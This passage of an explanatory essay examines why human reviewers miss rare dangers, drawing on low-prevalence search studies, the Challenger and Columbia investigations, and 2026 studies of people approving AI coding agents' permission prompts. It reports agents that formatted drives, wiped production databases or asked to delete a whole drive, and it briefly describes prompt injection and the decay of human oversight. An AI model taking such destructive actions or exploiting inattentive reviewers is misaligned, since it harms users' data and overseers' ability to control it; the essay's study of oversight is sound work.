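In the running example, the threshold is 199 × 1/400, or about 0.5, so she should reject a plan even when the evidence points slightly towards its being safe. If she only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, she would count both kinds of mistake equally, and the threshold would be 199.

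The table shows the consequences for a reviewer whose sensitivity would give her 7% misses and 7% false alarms with a neutral criterion. The miss rate matches the 2005 result at 50% prevalence, but the false-alarm rate is assumed. The average results don't include the effort of reading.

| Criterion | Failing plans missed | Safe plans rejected | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average result | 4% | 11% | +0.80 |
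| Neutral | 7% | 7% | +0.79 |
| High enough to miss 30% | 30% | 0.8% | +0.39 |
| Fewest mistakes | 62% | 0.05% | −0.25 |

A reviewer who tried to be right as often as possible would miss most of the failing plans and do worse than if she rejected everything. So some of the low-prevalence effect may be a sensible response to tasks where all errors count equally. It becomes harmful when a person applies the same standard to work where a miss does hundreds of times as much harm as a false alarm.

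Caruso and colleagues found that searchers' criterion shifted nearly one standard deviation more when they learned after each case whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. When people classify ambiguous items without feedback, their criterion can move the other way, so that they count milder examples as members of a category once clear examples become rare. A reviewer who never learned how her plans turned out might therefore start objecting to smaller risks. But if she sees each approved plan run successfully, she is more like a searcher with feedback.

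### Ending the search too soon

A second proposed cause is that people stop looking too early. In Wolfe and Van Wert's 2010 dual-threshold model, a searcher has one threshold for deciding that an item is a target and another for giving up. The threshold for giving up falls as targets become rare, so the searcher examines less of the scene. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports this account with studies in which people answered "absent" sooner and looked directly at fewer objects when targets were rare.

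When Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low prevalence effect, forcing people to respond more slowly did not improve detection. It should have helped if early quitting were the whole explanation. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the role of early quitting in dynamic search, where the display changes over time. How much early quitting matters may therefore depend on the task.

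Some people may also press "absent" out of habit before they have finished deciding. A reviewer who has clicked "approve" several hundred times could plausibly do the same. What people look for matters as well as how long they look. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added searches with known targets and feedback, which reduced misses mainly for the kind of target added. Participants' attention shifted towards the features of those targets, but they inspected no more items than before and their criterion didn't change.

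### Labelling rare cells

Companies often pay large groups of people to label the examples an AI system learns from. If these workers miss rare cases, the system may learn to miss them too. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for blast cells, which are cancerous, among images of white blood cells.

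Participants got no feedback on two-thirds of the images, and blast cells always made up 20% of these. They did get feedback on the other third, which determined their place in the contest. Epping and colleagues randomly assigned the platform's users to groups that saw blast cells in either 20% or 50% of the feedback images. Some groups answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

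When blast cells made up 20% of the feedback images, people missed about 35–40% of the blast cells in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the healthy cells. When blast cells made up 50% of the feedback images, people missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms in the images without feedback, even though blast cells were equally common in those images in both cases.

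Epping and colleagues describe the low-prevalence effect as a cognitive bias, but the contest also gave participants a reason to change their answers. They couldn't tell in advance which images counted towards their score, so if half of the scored images showed blast cells, answering "blast" more readily was a good way to win. The total prevalence of blast cells, across scored and unscored images, also differed between the groups, at 30% in one condition and 20% in the other. The experiment shows that the mix of feedback cases can change how many targets people miss, but it can't separate a change in expectations from a change in incentives.

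Combining several people's answers helped to a limited extent. With 20% feedback and yes-or-no answers, groups of nine still missed 28% of the blast cells. Averages of people's stated probabilities produced fewer misses, but were often too low. Epping and colleagues corrected probabilities with the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original probability and f is the corrected one. They used the feedback images, whose true labels they knew, to estimate α, which makes probabilities more or less extreme, and β, which raises or lowers all of them. Correcting each person's answers separately raised the miss rate for individuals to nearly 60%. Correcting the group averages as well cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Many images of blast cells had averages just under 50%, and the second correction moved them above it.

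Adding more people can even increase misses. Epping and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which students classified similar images and missed 51.1% of the blast cells at 10% prevalence. If each person has a probability p of being right, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is lower than p whenever p is below 0.5. It assumes that people's errors are independent, but in the reanalysis, too, groups of seven missed more of these cells than individuals did. An organisation that asks a second and third reviewer to approve the same plan can't count on them to catch what the first missed.

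The students in that experiment had practised with feedback but received none during the main task. The researchers had told them what share of the cells would be blasts. So a stated probability can produce the effect without a record of uneventful cases. Reading that only 0.5% of plans fail could make a repeat approver too afraid of failure when she weighs a plan as a gamble, yet slower to recognise a failing plan when she reads one.

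### From images to written plans

A plan stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, as a medical scan does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts scans with older vigilance experiments, in which people waited for brief signals. It also gives the prevalence of breast cancer in North American screening as three or four cases per 1,000 women, close to the 0.5% in the running example. None of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled used a prevalence below 1%.

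The shift in criterion is the most likely to carry over, because it concerns how much evidence people want before they say "yes". It also occurs when people listen for an unusual sound or decide whether two photographs show the same face. Early quitting may carry over to long plans, where a reviewer can skim the rest after reading a few routine steps, but it is less likely with a three-line plan, which leaves little to skip.

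Miss rates for baggage screening don't carry over to plan review, because a screener usually knows what a weapon looks like, while a dangerous plan may contain only ordinary commands. A reviewer might reread a step that deletes an old copy of a database and still approve it, because nothing in the plan shows that the copy is the only backup. Even if she took the risk seriously and looked long enough, she would need information from outside the plan to catch the problem.

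Searchers in these experiments only had to press a key, but a reviewer who rejects a plan may also have to explain her decision and delay a colleague's work, which could make her want even stronger evidence of danger. But she can ask the agent why a step is necessary or try the plan on a test system, which the searchers could not do.

A log of approvals, such as the answers people give to an AI agent's permission prompts, isn't enough to show which error a reviewer made. Reading times help a little, because someone who approves a 30-step plan after two seconds can't have read it. But a reviewer who spends five minutes on the plan may have noticed the dangerous step and accepted it, or may never have understood it.

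## Near misses and the normalization of deviance

A reviewer who notices a dangerous step and approves it anyway will usually find that nothing bad happens. Suppose an agent deletes the only backup of a database, and the database keeps running until someone makes a new copy. A disk fault before then would have destroyed the data. This near miss is evidence that the agent proposes dangerous plans, but it is easy to remember as another success. NASA managers saw many near misses before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, and gradually came to treat them as a reason to keep flying.

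### What a near miss reveals about the risk

In the running example, 0.5% of plans fail. Suppose this happens because 5% of plans contain a dangerous step, and a dangerous step does serious damage one time in ten. The 4.5% of plans that contain a dangerous step but do no serious damage are near misses. A reviewer who approves 100 plans has a 39% chance of seeing a failure, but a 99% chance of seeing at least one near miss, provided she recognises it.

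Counting near misses could therefore make up for much of the sampling error in a short record. If she counted nine of them in 100 approvals and no failures, she would estimate that about 9% of plans contain a dangerous step and about 0.9% fail, which is nearly twice the stated figure. If she counted the nine as successes, she would see 100 clean approvals, and the stated figure would seem too high. The failure estimate depends on how often a dangerous step does damage, which she may have to guess.

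People often count near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a fictional uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In another task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through possible bad weather. Those who knew about earlier near misses took more risk, which Dillon and Tinsley attributed to a lower sense of danger.

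Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that a near miss can also make people more careful. In their scenarios, which involved hazards such as hurricanes, people took fewer precautions when an earlier escape looked like a disaster that did not happen (a "resilient" near miss) and more when it looked like a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss).

Either reading can be correct. The escape shows that the system can survive a bad plan if a nightly copy would have restored the database, but not if the disk merely happened not to fail. The experiments used imagined or simulated hazards, so nobody had a home or a career at stake. They also provide little evidence about what happens when people see near misses for years, a question NASA's records help answer.

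### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a new edition of her 1996 book, calls what happened at NASA the normalization of deviance. In her account, the organisation went through the same cycle again and again:

1. Someone finds that a part has not behaved as the design requires.
2. The organisation formally records a possible danger.
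3. Engineers examine the evidence and look for a cause.
4. The organisation formally accepts the risk, perhaps after a small repair.
5. The next flight returns safely, and the damage that managers have already accepted becomes the standard for judging new damage.

Each decision may be only slightly more permissive than the last, but because nobody compares the latest damage with the original standard, the group can move a long way from that standard without noticing.

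The damaged parts were rubber O-rings in the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Workers assembled each booster from segments at the launch site, and two rings sealed each "field joint" between segments. The primary ring was supposed to hold back the hot gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. Similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. By that standard, any damage meant the design was not working.

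Doubts about the joint began well before the first flight. In a 1977 test the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design did not change.

The table below shows what inspectors found after each flight. Erosion means gas burned away part of a ring, and blow-by means gas or soot got past it. Temperatures are joint temperatures at launch.

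| Flight | Temperature (°F) | Field joints | Nozzle joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-1, April 1981 | 66 | no damage | no damage |
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70 | erosion | no damage |
| STS-3 to STS-5, 1982 | 68–80 | no damage found (STS-4's boosters sank) | no damage found |
| STS-6, April 1983 | 67 | no damage | signs of heat |
| STS-7 to STS-9, 1983 | 70–73 | no damage | no damage |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57 | erosion | erosion |
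| 41-C, April 1984 | 63 | signs of heat | erosion |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 70 | erosion | erosion, blow-by |
| 41-G and 51-A, late 1984 | 67 | no damage | no damage |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53 | erosion and blow-by, heat on a secondary ring | blow-by |
| 51-D, April 1985 | 67 | no damage | erosion |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75 | no damage | erosion of both rings, blow-by |
| 51-G, June 1985 | 70 | no damage | erosion, blow-by |
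| 51-F, July 1985 | 81 | no damage | signs of heat |
| 51-I, August 1985 | 76 | no damage | erosion |
| 51-J, October 1985 | 79 | no damage | no damage |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75 | blow-by | erosion |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 76 | no damage | erosion, blow-by |
| 61-C, January 1986 | 58 | erosion | erosion, blow-by |

Inspectors found damage or signs of heat after two of the eight flights they could check before 1984 and after 12 of the 15 that followed, but all 24 crews came home.

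On STS-2, gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion inspectors ever found on a primary ring in a field joint. NASA held a series of readiness reviews before each launch, from the contractor up to headquarters, but nobody raised the erosion in any of the reviews before the next flight. So NASA first accepted the erosion without the formal steps in Vaughan's cycle.

In December 1982 Marshall formally conceded that the secondary ring might not seal after the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as one with no reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before STS-6 flew. Several managers still believed the secondary ring would work except in extreme cases.

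The erosion on 41-B in 1984 led to the first full defence of flying with damaged rings. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still sealed in a laboratory test. Headquarters approved the next flight on that basis, although the margin was less than 6%. The accepted limit on erosion had risen from zero to 0.090 inches.

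In January 1985, the shuttle mission 51-C launched after the coldest weather of any flight up to then. Soot got past the primary O-rings in two field joints, and for the first time a secondary O-ring showed the effect of heat. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, thought this was far more serious than any earlier blow-by. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperatures made blow-by more likely, but that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Managers at Marshall saw an 18-page analysis, while headquarters saw one chart, which did not mention temperature.

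Three months later, a primary ring in one of 51-B's nozzle joints never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches of rubber, and the secondary ring behind it also eroded. Thiokol had by then lowered its estimate of the maximum possible erosion to 0.070 inches, so the primary ring lost 2.4 times that amount. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which required reviewers to address the problem before each flight. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

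Mulloy explained the failed ring by pointing to the leak check, in which workers pumped air between the two rings before launch. He believed the pressure used on 51-B, 100 pounds per square inch, had been too low to expose a bad primary ring, and that 200 would. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, managers should have doubted it for the field joints too.

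The leak check itself caused damage, because the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As the pressure in the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but wanted to be sure the rings could seal. Knowing one cause of the damage probably made it less alarming, although they still could not predict how bad it would be.

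On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, and the joints would be at 31°F by launch time. Managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred in both cold and warm weather. The Commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage in a field joint, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 250. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included because most of them happened in warm weather.

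### Feynman's objection to counting successes

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA staff's estimates of the chance that a flight would end in disaster. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

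The failure record of earlier rockets was closer to the engineers' estimates. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. Estimates of the failure rate of the shuttle's main engines varied as widely. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000.

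The shuttle's first 24 flights, all safe, were weak evidence for choosing between the engineers' risk estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% on the engineers' figure and 99.98% on the managers', so the record was only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right. The loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely if the engineers were right.

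Feynman's main point was that the flights had not gone as planned, and it did not rely on how few flights there had been. Nobody had designed the rings to erode, so erosion was a sign that engineers did not understand the joint, and it might be worse next time. Officials had noted that erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The bridge may still be standing, but it has no safety factor, because its beams were not supposed to crack at all under that load.

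The erosion calculation had a similar weakness. Feynman found that engineers had fitted a formula to scattered data, and some points lay at twice the predicted value. A prediction of 0.090 inches could therefore have been much too low even if the joint behaved as before.

Feynman found a clearer example of a moving standard in the main engines. To certify an engine for a given running time, NASA had originally required two sample engines to run for twice that time without failing. It later applied the rule to separate parts. It then allowed one set of turbine blades 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had found cracks in one such set after that running time. Eventually, managers counted only a broken blade as a failure and treated cracks as a maintenance problem. Feynman conceded that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly, but he doubted that anyone knew they did.

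William Starbuck and Frances Milliken called the same tendency "fine-tuning" in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). After repeated successes, managers begin to see safety margins as waste and trim them a little at a time. Each success after a cut seems to justify a further cut, until the organisation cuts too far and something fails.

Organisations often have good reason to relax a standard. The first rule may have been stricter than necessary, and the people who wrote it knew less than their successors. Thiokol had evidence that a damaged ring could seal, including a test in which a ring with a 0.125-inch cut held. If a team understands why a departure is harmless, it should be able to predict how large the next one could be. The damage on 51-B showed that such a prediction had failed, and that failure should have counted for more than the shuttle's safe return.

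### Foam strikes on Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle when it re-entered the atmosphere. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA had normalized foam strikes in the same way it had normalized eroded O-rings.

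The Space Shuttle's original design did not allow for foam strikes, but foam had come off the left bipod ramp, a part of the external tank, on about 10% of the flights for which pictures existed. NASA already replaced damaged heat-shield tiles after every flight, so foam damage looked like routine maintenance. Staff called such events "in-family", meaning within past experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this past experience to an elastic waistband, because it stretched to hold each larger departure from the design.

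In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck one of the boosters on flight STS-112. NASA had formally classed earlier foam losses from the bipod ramp as anomalies, but managers gave this one a lower status. They set a deadline after the next flight for dealing with it, then postponed that deadline until after the flight on which Columbia was lost. Nobody tested what foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

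Feynman compared flying with eroded rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is no comfort about the next. The Board objected that a person who plays Russian roulette knows she may be about to die, whereas NASA's staff judged each launch separately and believed it was safe. The comparison still describes the danger to the crew, but it is misleading about what managers thought they were doing. A reviewer who approves a risky plan may be just as unaware that she is gambling.

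One parallel in the Board's account is doubtful. The Board says NASA first gave the booster joint its highest risk category and later demoted it, but documents in the Commission's report show the joint moving up to that category in 1982. Managers became more permissive while the official label became stricter. However, staff did mark the O-ring problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch, apparently by mistake.

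### Why people who followed the rules accepted the damage

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the Commission's findings suggested that managers had broken rules under pressure to launch. But in the original documents, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it.

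In *System Effects*, a later chapter on both accidents, Vaughan explains how engineers came to discount the warnings. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage often followed one with a lot, and engineers concluded that their repair had worked. Others seemed weak because the circumstances were so unusual. After 51-C, for example, engineers thought such cold weather was unlikely to return to Florida. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed normal.

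She also blames budget and schedule pressure. NASA stopped flights to repair faults it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But it would not delay the schedule to thoroughly study a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

The organisation's structure made it harder for outsiders to correct the engineers closest to the problem. Senior reviewers depended on those engineers for information, and each level passed its conclusions up to the next. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because information can fail to reach people even if nobody is hiding it.

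According to the Commission, the people who decided to launch did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings, and probably would not have launched if they had. Vaughan disagrees, writing that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and that the prevailing belief was that it was safe to fly anyway. She overstates how many people knew, since NASA's chief astronaut called the joint a secret that nobody he knew had heard about. But headquarters did receive a detailed briefing in August 1985. The briefing described the lack of a good backup in the field joint as "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Officials who relied on that conclusion could have known the whole history of damage without seeing a reason to stop.

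The two accidents are weaker evidence than they may appear. Vaughan worked on the Columbia investigation as a researcher and writer, so the Board's conclusion doesn't independently support her theory. Investigators also studied these problems because they ended in disaster. Engineers may have accepted many other anomalies that never caused harm, and without a count of those we can't say how often accepting an anomaly leads to an accident.

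### How normalization differs from underweighting

In both normalization of deviance and the description-experience gap, a run of good results makes people less cautious. A single reviewer can underweight a rare failure without ever having seen a warning sign, but normalization requires a group to share a standard, notice a departure from it, and accept that departure in a way that shapes later decisions.

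Reliance on small samples might help explain why a disaster seemed remote to NASA's managers, who had 24 safe returns to remember and no losses. But it can't explain why they stopped worrying about damaged rings, because someone who recalled five of the last 15 flights at random would almost certainly think of at least one with damage. The managers remembered the damage but no longer saw it as a warning.

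A related explanation applies to individuals as well as groups. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government health agency, compares normalization with status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. In both cases, people interpret a warning to fit what they already believe. A reviewer working alone might talk herself out of her own rule this way, but she would have no colleagues to pick up the exception from her. In an organisation, exceptions passed on to colleagues are a large part of why normalization is hard to reverse.

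At NASA the description of the risk itself changed, whereas in the gamble experiments it stayed the same and participants gave it less weight. An engineer who joined in 1984 and read that 0.090 inches of erosion was acceptable would have adopted a standard that had grown less cautious over several years, without having watched a launch. Similarly, a new reviewer could follow her team's guidelines exactly and approve plans that the people who first wrote the guidelines would have rejected.

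Relaxing after near misses is a worse mistake than relaxing too much after ordinary successes. A reviewer with a long clean record may be right to lower her estimate of the risk if the stated figure was uncertain, though she may lower it too far. A series of near misses that nobody can fully explain is a reason to raise the estimate, so people who become less cautious after such a series are adjusting in the wrong direction.

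The two processes could reinforce each other. If a team decides that deleting the only backup is acceptable as long as the database is running, it will stop recording such plans as near misses. Its records will then look cleaner, and the next stated risk may seem exaggerated. This is an inference from the gamble experiments and the shuttle investigations, neither of which tested the two processes together.

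### Uses of the term about AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to language models in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, 2025). He argues that developers should treat a model's output as untrusted and put security checks between it and anything it can affect. Instead, companies increasingly let models act directly. Most of the time this works, so they relax their checks or drop human oversight. He is particularly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email.

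Rehberger also points to agents that have formatted hard drives or wiped a production database. Yet companies keep releasing agents while warning customers that those agents might compromise their systems. He describes "temporary" shortcuts that become normal practice, and he blames competition and the rush to automate, much as Vaughan blames NASA's schedule.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes serious, well-publicised economic harm. His worry is partly about companies that have never suffered an attack, which may think their defences are good when nobody has yet tried to break them. But researchers keep demonstrating attacks that work, which gives companies warnings they can act on. These demonstrations are more like the 1977 test of the booster joint than a near miss, because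 they reveal a weakness before chance affects the outcome.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve or reject an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and soon a poor one (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). He compared them with a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but misses a real emergency after weeks of false alarms. The article gives no data for this decline, so his claim is an experienced practitioner's opinion.

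All three use the term more loosely than Vaughan does. Bruce Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, quotes a common definition, in which people become so used to deviant behaviour that they no longer notice how far they have exceeded their own safety rules. His example is a 2014 plane crash whose pilots had ignored checklists. That definition suits people who take shortcuts, but NASA's staff mostly followed their procedures, and those procedures allowed the technical standard to slip.

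The table compares the AI cases with the shuttle on the three conditions in Vaughan's account.

| Case | Did the group have its own standard? | Did it notice a departure? | Did accepting the departure change later decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-rings and foam | yes | yes | yes, according to NASA's records |
| Companies that release agents despite known attacks | unclear | yes | plausible, but without internal records |
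| Teams that drop human review because "it worked last time" | yes, if they once required review | not necessarily | yes, if the exception becomes the rule |
| Nurses who stop responding to alarms | yes | perhaps | only if colleagues adopt the habit |
| A reviewer whose attention declines | perhaps | not necessarily | no |

Rehberger's case against AI companies comes closest. The main doubt is whether they ever held the standard he says they have abandoned. Security engineers may agree that a model's output should be treated as untrusted, but a company that never built its products on that principle has not drifted from it. Companies that warn their customers also still recognise the danger, whereas NASA's managers came to believe there was little danger. They may have decided that the benefits are worth the risk, especially if their customers would bear most of the losses.

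Brandwine's tired reviewer is a better fit for the evidence on checking than for Vaughan's theory. She may approve a dangerous plan because she has stopped reading, without noticing any departure from a standard. People also learn different things from false alarms and near misses. A nurse who ignores an alarm after hundreds of false ones has correctly learned that it is often false, even if she applies that lesson too broadly, while an engineer who ignores erosion has dismissed a real fault.

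For example, a team of reviewers might have a rule that no agent may delete a backup until someone has tested another copy. An agent breaks the rule, nothing is lost, and the team records the exception as acceptable because the database was stable. A month later, the team approves the deletion of two backups and cites the earlier case. This team would meet all three conditions. To show that it did, an investigator would need the original rule and the reasons the team gave for each exception.

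## What reviewers of AI agents do as they gain experience

Several studies from 2026 measure how people review the actions, plans and code of AI agents. People generally approve more as they gain experience, and some look less closely. But none of the studies gave reviewers the probability of a serious failure, so the results can't show whether a clean record leads people to discount a stated risk. At least four explanations fit the results. People may underweight rare failures, get tired, approve out of habit, or have good reason to trust the agent.

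### One dangerous command among routine ones

Coding agents write and run software on a user's computer. One such agent, Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people use these permission prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

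Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command.

That is far too few for approval to be worthwhile in the running example, where a reviewer has to catch just over half of the failing plans to break even, not counting the effort of reading. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of them and never rejected a safe plan would lose about 0.73 units per plan.

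Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. We would expect this decline if uneventful approvals make people less careful. However, about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, so a long run of prompts can't explain most of the misses. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

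The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Some may have reasoned that a destructive command couldn't destroy anything of value. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic published the result when it announced that an automated check would replace manual approval as the default for most individual and team plans. It therefore had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The article describes the planted commands only as "clearly dangerous", so readers cannot judge how easy they were to recognise.

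### Routine prompts and whole plans

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show whether they read the prompts, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% if 1 command in 200 were dangerous, but Anthropic sees it as a sign that many users click through without reading. It is more informative to compare the 3% of prompts that users reject with the 5% of dangerous commands that testers blocked late in a session. The two groups and their work differed, but the figures are close enough to suggest that a prompt's content made little difference to those testers.

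Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so people who accept nearly every command still often object when the agent asks about the work as a whole. A rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach, and someone checking whether a 30-step plan does what she wanted could still overlook a deletion in step 19. But reading a plan often gives her something to correct. This might explain part of the difference between plans and commands, because people in the experiments by Roth and colleagues checked much more when checking brought a small, regular reward. Anthropic gives no figures on whether users reject fewer plans as they gain experience.

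Many users no longer see every permission prompt, so the 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

People can do much better when harmful requests are common and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

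The difference from Anthropic's 13.6% is in the direction the low-prevalence effect predicts, but the tasks have little in common. Yan described each action in plain language, and some of the unrequested actions were nearly harmless. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

### What developers say about their own habits

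In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people were reporting on themselves. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default.

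Most respondents said they take more care when the risk is higher. Three quarters (76.6%) said they look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee recalled an agent asking to delete the whole C drive. When an agent wants to delete something, this person asks it why and, if there is a good reason, prefers to delete the item by hand.

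This strategy works only if the reviewer notices that a request is unusual. A developer who skims 60 ordinary requests may intend to stop at a dangerous one and still approve it without noticing. Such lapses could explain why developers in the survey describe themselves as selective while most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, although the two groups were different people.

The researchers recruited volunteers for the survey through professional contacts, social media and online forums. The survey can't show how much less careful anyone became, or whether that was a mistake.

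### From approving each step to watching the work

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* measures changes within a single session. An earlier report, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compares users with different amounts of experience over several months. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

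Interruptions also became more common. People with about 10 sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, which gives up the chance to stop an action before it happens. One interpretation is that people become less cautious. Anthropic prefers another, that they supervise differently. New users check each step beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

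The rise in interruptions partly supports Anthropic's interpretation, because people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more. But most interruptions don't seem to concern danger. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, and the most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop the agent when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The rates are also averages over everyone with similar experience, so users who still approved actions by hand could have made many of the interruptions while others let the agent run unwatched.

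Watching is also a poor substitute for approval when an action is quick and permanent. A user who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but if it deletes the only backup, she may find out too late. In a separate sample of agent actions from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Watching may therefore be adequate for nearly all actions but fail for the few that could cause serious, permanent harm.

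The comparison may exaggerate how much individuals change. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most to let the agent run from the start, and some people who suffered a serious failure may have left early, as the hot stove effect predicts. Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences. It also says experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

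Some evidence suggests that more trust was reasonable. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and success on typical hard tasks is weak evidence about rare disasters.

### Approvals of AI-written code

Developers usually change a shared codebase by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that someone else reviews first. The reviewer can approve it, ask for changes, or only comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of pull requests that AI agents submitted to public software projects over about seven months in 2025. They focused on 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 and who together wrote 11,429 reviews.

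The table compares the first and last tenths of the reviews, ordered by how many the reviewer had already done.

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
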